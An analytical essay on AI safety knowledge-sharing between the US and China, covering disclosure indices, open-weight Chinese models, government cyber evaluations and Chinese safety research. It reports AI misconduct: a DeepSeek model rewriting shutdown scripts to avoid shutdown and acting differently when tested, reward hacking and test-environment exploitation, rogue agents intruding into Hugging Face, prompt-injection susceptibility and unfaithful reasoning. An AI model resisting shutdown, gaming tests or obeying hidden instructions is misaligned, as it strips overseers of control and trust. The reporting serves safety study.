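AI companies publish many safety policies, which are easy to release and good for a company's reputation. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published one, along with rules on what customers may do with their models.

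Outsiders find it harder to learn whether companies follow their safety rules when those rules become inconvenient. In July 2026 a third-party review concluded that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A Chinese regulator who wants to copy an American safety framework can download it today, but to find out whether it works, they would need to know how staff applied it to a particular model and who overruled them.

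### Is the West now most open about safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more about safety than about how they build their models. Each satisfies seven of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, but of the 26 on training data and computing power, OpenAI satisfies one and Anthropic three. Google also discloses more about safety, but it discloses too little overall for the difference to mean much. Meta, by contrast, satisfies one of the ten safety indicators and has been more willing to explain how it builds its models.

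This weakens the critics' case in one respect. A joint agency would deal mainly in safety knowledge, and two of the leading American companies already publish much of theirs, so the agency would have less to pass on. Knowledge about training would help China most in the commercial race, but American companies are most secretive about it, and a safety agency would have little reason to ask for it.

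But the index does not measure how much safety knowledge companies leave unpublished. A company earns a point for listing the risks it considered, however much more its staff know about them. OpenAI and Anthropic hold back working tests, successful jailbreaks and full incident records, among other things. This material may be a small part of what they know about safety, but it is probably the part another developer would most like to have, and it is also the most dangerous to share.

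Western developers now share some of their frontier AI work with the US government rather than the public. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed that month to report malicious activity to the government and to work with it on security protocols for future models. American officials may therefore be able to contribute more to a joint agency than the companies' publications suggest.

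### Who may use the models

Chinese researchers can read public system cards, but they often cannot legally test the models described in them. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, even those operating abroad.

These bans do not stop everyone. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", though, as the Los Angeles Times reported, it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Distilling a model requires getting answers from it, so if the memo is right, many people in China have found ways to get access. The bans may do more to stop a Chinese university that follows the rules and wants to run safety tests than a company that is willing to break the rules to copy the model.

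Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The refusal is weaker evidence of a special policy towards China than the company's ownership rule, because Anthropic was also withholding the model from the general public.

The US government imposed the most drastic restriction on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

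Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak. It objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that fears of unauthorised Chinese access and a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also played a part.

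The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available around the world the next day. For those 18 days the order treated British and Chinese users alike, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards weeks earlier. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, so the British staff of a joint agency could lose access to an American model as suddenly as their Chinese colleagues.

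## What does the West learn from China's open-weight models?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, four of China's leading developers, have posted the weights of many of their best models online, where American labs can download them as easily as Chinese labs can. If Western researchers learn much from these weights, the West is already learning from China without a joint agency.

### What comes with a release

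A new model in the DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot) or GLM (Z.ai) series usually comes with its weights, a licence, code for running it and a technical report. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, train it further, record what happens inside it as it answers, or remove its safeguards. The report describes the model's design and outlines its training.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, shows how much such a release can contain. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 "expert" networks, and saves computation by using only 16 of them for any one request. Moonshot also described two changes to how information persists across the model's layers, and claimed that they made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2. Rivals can read about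 the design and try it. Outsiders know much less about Claude. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, could say only that Kimi K3's size is at the upper end of the possible range for Claude Opus.

Developers usually leave out the training data, most of the training code, records of failed runs and details of their internal safety tests. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of the 31 models had results available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis warned that a company may run tests without publishing them. Its figure looks worse than Concordia's finding that five of ten developers reported safety results, partly because SemiAnalysis counts every size and version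 of a model separately.

The technical reports do describe some failures. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, searched them for accidents involving AI agents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, he reports finding agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed a developer's internal systems. None of the reports described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another company. He also cites a June paper from Alibaba's Qwen team on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The team concluded that developers cannot eliminate the problem with patches, because any model will eventually exploit an imperfect scoring rule if trained long enough. American developers have the same problem and can read the paper for free.

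### What DeepSeek-R1 taught

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell it. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also published a working method for training such a model. OpenAI had sold one, o1, since the previous September but had not explained how it was trained.

It started with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it maths and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions. A program then gave each one a reward for being correct, plus a reward for putting the reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek compared the solutions within each group using a simple formula:

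**advantage = (solution's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation**

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the four correct ones and less likely to write ones like the other 12. If 12 of the 16 are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of only about +0.6, so the model learns more from a correct solution when correct solutions are rare. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem.

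Older methods usually trained a second model to estimate how well the first was doing. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computing power. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1, called R1-Zero, with this method alone and no human-written examples of reasoning, and its score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and further rounds of training later.

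In September 2025 *Nature* published a version reviewed by eight referees, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. At the referees' request, DeepSeek added details about its data and R1's safety. It also disclosed that the reasoning training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek had also described two approaches that failed, which companies rarely do.

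Western groups began testing the method within days. Hugging Face launched Open-R1 to rebuild what DeepSeek had not released, mainly the data and the training code. At Berkeley, Jiayi Pan and colleagues used a similar method to teach a small Qwen model a number game for less than $30 in computing costs. The French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified form of GRPO. These groups learned how to train models to reason, whereas a company that only runs R1 on its servers may learn very little about how DeepSeek made it.

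### Downloads and products

The best public record of how widely people use these models comes from Hugging Face, where most developers post open weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the site. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American ones for just under 16%. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that 63% of the modified versions of existing models that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

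Both figures are more than a year old, but there are more recent signs of heavy use. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek V4.1 was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October 2026. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The DeepSeek model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

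But not every Chinese release spreads widely. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, looked at Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a month after its release in November 2025. People had downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Download counts are a poor measure of learning because they only measure requests for files. One company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, while another company may download it once and serve a million customers. The counts also don't show who is downloading, and some of the demand for Chinese models comes from China. The number of modified models is no better as a measure, because it includes copies of Qwen that someone merely compressed to fit on a laptop.

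Products built on these models are better evidence. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into its own training. Anysphere therefore got a strong base model that would have been very expensive to train from scratch, and learned to improve on it.

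Congress later requested documents from both companies and from DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The committee wants Americans to depend less on these models but, like Chesky, says they are popular because they cost little, companies can customise them, and they perform almost as well as the leading American models. It also warned that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If so, some knowledge also flows from the United States to China.

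### Safety research that needs the weights

Western safety researchers use Chinese models because they can inspect how they work inside. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were alarming, including that AI should enslave humans. The team had trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, so they could change the model's behaviour but could not see what had changed inside it. They found a weaker version of the same effect in an open-weight Qwen model.

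Others then used Qwen to look for the cause. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the effect more cleanly by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In a companion study of a larger Qwen model, the same group identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad answers. They then removed this pattern, which no outsider could have done with GPT-4o, and most of the bad behaviour went away, even in copies of the model trained on different data.

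The effect also appeared in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so this work could have been done without Qwen. But Qwen comes in many sizes, which makes it easy to check whether a result holds in larger models.

American companies also study Chinese models. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models hints to test questions and checked how often models that used a hint said so in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but this result suggests they would miss much of it in either country's models.

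Researchers can also be misled because Chinese developers withhold their training data. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Llama models and the fully open Olmo models gained far less from random rewards. Something in Qwen's earlier training probably explains the difference, but outsiders cannot check what it was. A safety researcher who tests a new method only on Qwen may therefore get a result that does not hold for other models.

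### Did a Chinese model contain the Hugging Face attack?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, in its response. Some accounts give the model much more credit. Mint ran the headline *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote that the agent was "ultimately contained with assistance from" the Chinese model, and concluded that countries need each other when AI fails.

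Hugging Face's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), says more modestly that the company "investigated with" GLM-5.2. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company's AI-based alert system detected the intrusion, and staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands, so staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers. This also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

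Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC that the team switched to GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model". This probably means that the model helped people understand the attack, which helped them stop it. The team chose GLM-5.2 because it was capable, had looser safeguards than the American services and ran on their own machines. An American open-weight model of the same quality would have worked as well, but according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June.

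### What American government testers have found

The US government can also learn about Chinese models by testing them. CAISI has done this repeatedly since 2025, and the table lists its evaluations, newest first.

| Chinese model | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber ability | The most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind American models |
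| Kimi K3 (July 2026), with Britain's institute | 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws and a simulated attack on a company network | Far behind the best American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability, cyber ability and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which is six months older, and to Opus 4.6 on cyber, which is four months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | Combined score for general ability | About eight months behind |
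| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Eight benchmarks, and political questions in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (2025) | 19 benchmarks against four American models | Behind on almost all, and much easier to hijack |

Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports the GLM-5.3 estimate, which came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the V4 Pro result.

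*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, is the most detailed account of a single test. The two institutes first asked Kimi K3 to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did.

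The institutes then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

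CAISI has also found weaknesses that a Chinese developer might prefer not to publicize. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that in CAISI's first evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. V3.1 agents followed an instruction to send phishing emails 48% of the time, while GPT-5 agents never did. On political questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Other testers report similar gaps in safeguards. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models.

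Once a developer releases a model's weights, CAISI can run tests like these without anyone's permission. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released it. For Kimi K3, however, the institutes published their results a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They said the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they did not say whether Moonshot helped. By contrast, they tested American closed models with some safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot do without the developer's help.

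Private testers have the same freedom. Reuters reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. The model also copied code from memory after the testers had told it not to. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos. China's government would have trouble hiding GLM-5.3's capabilities from the United States even if it wanted to. But Americans can learn only from Z.ai how it tested the model and what it found in versions it never released.

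### How far behind are they?

A developer that trails its rivals may have less to teach them. Researchers usually express the gap in months, by finding when the best closed model first reached a Chinese model's score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a different set of cyber tests for GLM-5.3 and found a gap of six to seven months, as reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

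The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the top American model 65 points on a widely used index and the top Chinese model 47, and estimated that China's lag could grow to nine months. The index had recently changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Tom's Hardware attributes the expected slowdown mainly to tighter American rules on renting chips and to stronger defences against distillation.

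Most of the estimates in months put the gap at four to eight, which is small by the standards of most technologies. But thezvi, who put Kimi K3 about six months behind, noted that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in six months than they used to. An American frontier company therefore probably learns little from what a Chinese model can do, because its own models could do it half a year earlier. It may still learn from how the developer built the model with fewer and worse chips. University researchers and start-ups have more to gain, since they could never have trained a model of this quality and the leading American companies will not give them the weights of their models.

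### How much came from American models?

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers got part of this ability by distilling American models. If so, some of what the West learns from China's open-weight models originally came from American ones.

The most specific public accusation came from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders cannot check the numbers or tell how much the exchanges improved any particular model. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fake accounts to collect answers from American models. The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends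 on this practice. Part of its evidence is classified.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the charge, according to Tom's Hardware. During the review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after Kimi K3's launch, China's commerce ministry responded, according to Xiao, that such proposals reflected double standards and "AI hegemonism". The ministry criticized American policy but did not address whether Moonshot had distilled anything.

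Independent observers tend to think that distillation happened but explains only part of the result. Thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Claude to some extent, but that Kimi K3's size explains many of its gains. The White House memo of April 2026 claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear to match it on selected tests. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a security blog, disputed this. GLM-5.1, allegedly a distilled copy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on the blog's private test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. One private test cannot settle the matter, but GLM-5.1's makers never saw the test, so the model must have learned something from a source other than Opus 4.6.

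The accusation also applies more to a model's abilities than to the methods used to build it. Copying Claude's answers would not have taught Moonshot how to arrange 896 expert networks, since Anthropic doesn't reveal how it builds Claude. The Berkeley group taught a small model to reason through a number game by rewarding correct answers, without giving it a stronger model's reasoning to imitate. When Western developers adopt GRPO or a new Chinese network design, they are mostly learning from Chinese researchers.

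### Will the releases continue?

Some of China's best models are already closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, only through its own services, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has kept its main Doubao models closed.

The terms for open models are also changing. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committee describes the cheap releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent before charging them. The Chinese government has said that it wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the committee also says that leading Chinese developers lose money on every release, which would give them a reason to start charging regardless of the government's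 strategy.

Safety may become another reason to hold models back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while security partners it had vetted tested the model, then released them under a permissive licence. Z.ai has since become less open about the software flaws GLM-5.3 finds. Colville reports that the company removed a public list of these flaws and said it would publish later findings through state databases.

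If the releases stopped, Western laboratories would still have the Chinese models they have already downloaded and could keep using them in experiments on why models misbehave. But CAISI would lose its easiest way to find out what the newest Chinese models can do.

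## What do Chinese safety research and regulation reveal?

CAISI can download a Chinese model and measure what it does, but those tests don't show what the developer found before release, what the regulator asked for, or which dangers Chinese scientists take seriously. Outsiders depend on papers, test reports and official documents for that information, and China now publishes a great many of them.

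Much of this material reaches English-speaking readers through Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that counts China's safety papers, runs a public scoreboard of model risks and tests models for a fee. It calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" in a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models that it wrote with the developer Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). It also promotes exchange with the West. It helped host a workshop on AI crises with Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups on the sidelines of the 2026 Munich Security Conference, according to its newsletter AI Safety in China. Concordia therefore has a reason to make Chinese safety work look substantial, and a commercial reason not to offend Chinese developers. Several of its findings are unflattering, and those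 are the easiest to trust.

### Counting the papers

Concordia released the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July. Thorbecke's column, which The Korea Times ran as *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, cites the report's best-known finding, that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Output rose from about 36 papers to 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 technical papers a month, averaged over six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial portion of them. If both editions counted papers in the same way, output almost quadrupled in about two years.

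The total depends on which papers qualify as frontier safety research. A paper on how to stop a chatbot leaking passwords, for example, could be included or left out. The 60% figure also compares two single months, so a quiet June or a busy April could explain part of it. Still, the growth since 2024 is large enough that it is probably real.

The topics have changed too. In 2024 Concordia singled out work on unlearning (making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge), misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". It reported that by 2026 Chinese concern had moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do, because companies were releasing agents that act on their own. AI Safety in China has listed papers on safer protein models and measuring whether agents can copy themselves. Western researchers work on the same problems and can use the results.

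Most of the research groups are at universities, and some are at state institutes, EconoTimes reports. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks published in February, has 21 authors from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related bodies. Independent groups are scarce because they have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. China has hundreds of billionaires, but its 2016 Charity Law puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and no large private funder of safety research has emerged. ChinaTalk's writer met people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had almost nowhere to do it. The state, the universities and a few firms that sell safety services do most of the work, and none of them is well placed to publish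 findings that would embarrass a national champion.

Outsiders can also learn very little about how safe a Chinese product is from counting papers. A university paper on hijacked agents shows that the researchers understand the problem, and an American developer can use their solution the day it is published. But only tests of Alibaba's and ByteDance's models can show whether those companies have used it too.

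### Tests of named models

The Shanghai AI Lab, whose 2025 tests covered 18 models, works from a risk framework it wrote with Concordia. The framework covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. Each area has two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model past the yellow line shows early warning signs, and its developer should strengthen safeguards and control its release. A model past the red line poses an intolerable risk, and the developer should suspend its development or release. The lab's guiding idea, which it calls the AI-45° Law, is that safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph.

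In the 2025 tests, every model fell in the green or yellow zone. Western developers set their own thresholds, so a yellow rating in Shanghai has no exact equivalent in an American system card. But the framework shows foreigners at what point a leading state-backed laboratory thinks a developer should stop.

An update from the lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), focused on five areas, leaving out biology, chemistry and collusion. The researchers set harder cyberattack scenarios, tested how well one language model could persuade another, and studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and tools. They also proposed and tested countermeasures, which Western developers can try on their own agents.

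The Shanghai lab can't order a company to stop at a red line. But its director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs the AI safety working group set up in March 2026 by TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards. The lab's publications may therefore be a fair guide to what the state will later ask of companies. At the group's first meeting, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, which would be suitable work for a joint agency.

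The first report from Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which Concordia summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gave models a risk index in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Within a year the highest index had risen by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, while DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese developer MiniMax showed early spikes followed by declines. GPT and Claude are not less capable than the Chinese models, so good safeguards evidently lower the index. Concordia, which is based in Beijing, was therefore reporting that the American models had better safeguards.

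In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August, according to AI Safety in China, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The new version may explain part of that rise, since changing the tests can also raise an index.

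A much fuller account of one model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia says that they agreed the fee in advance, that Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model in cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can put around a model on its own servers.

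The results were not all favorable to DeepSeek. The new version was safer than its predecessor, but attackers who kept adapting their jailbreaks cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. In Concordia's tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

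The model's dangerous abilities were more limited. It could help a person find and exploit a software flaw, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with laboratory problems. In all five areas it remained below both the best closed model and the best open-weight model.

Concordia advises caution about the shutdown figures, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and might behave differently elsewhere. The model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. OpenAI found the same tendency in its own agents after the Hugging Face attack, so testers in both countries share a problem they could discuss.

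CAISI's tests had already shown that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones and had weaker safeguards. Testers paid by DeepSeek broadly agreed with those paid by the US government, which makes both sets of findings more believable. The agreement also means the Americans had learned the main points without Chinese help. Concordia could only send the model requests and read its answers, which an outside tester in the United States could also do. DeepSeek's own staff may know much more about how the model went wrong during training, and an exchange would have to get that information from them.

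### What the companies publish

Few Chinese companies publish anything this thorough. Concordia credited five of ten leading developers with reporting safety results, but one release in a year was enough to count.

SemiAnalysis used a stricter method and got a much lower figure, 3.6% of releases. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched their model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the statement doesn't show how any particular model did.

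In October, The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Concordia's assessment has since provided such tests for one DeepSeek model. If "0813" in the model's name is its release date, users had it for more than three months before they could read the results.

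SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so the 3.6% is weaker evidence of a gap with America than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety results for their main models, but nobody has counted all their minor versions by the same rules. Chinese companies scored not far behind American ones on the transparency index, but the index covers far more than safety, and a company can earn points for explaining how it built a model even if it barely tested it.

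Chinese companies have promised more than they have documented. In December 2024, several signed an AI safety pledge that proposed a testing system for their models. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics. SemiAnalysis later examined 857 releases from nine companies, including five of these six, and found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. Some of the releases predate the pledge, and the companies may have kept their word in private. In February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments, on AI agents, which outsiders will also have trouble checking.

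### What the state tests, and what it keeps

Chinese officials can see some of what the companies don't publish. Companies must register public AI services with the regulator, which does not publish their filings. An American researcher can learn from the rules what a company must submit, but not what it submitted or how the officials judged it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models itself. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added tests for frontier dangers such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for industries such as energy, finance and transport. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies register to take part. A company that expects to do badly may therefore be able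 to stay away.

CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A Western developer can learn from this that the weakness is common, but a Western government would have to test Chinese products itself to find out which ones have it. The published results have also covered less than the full benchmark. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again left out much of the new list.

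Incident reporting follows a similar pattern. Rules from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. As Colville points out, no comprehensive federal law requires public disclosure in the United States either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have recently described several of their own incidents publicly. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, so an employee who wanted to disclose an incident to the public would have little protection.

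RAND thought that Washington could learn from China's experience with incident reporting. Public documents show how the system is supposed to work, including who must report and to whom, but not how many AI incidents companies have reported or whether the reports helped prevent later incidents. Those records are a good example of undisclosed knowledge that only an exchange could provide, and Beijing already has whatever companies have filed.

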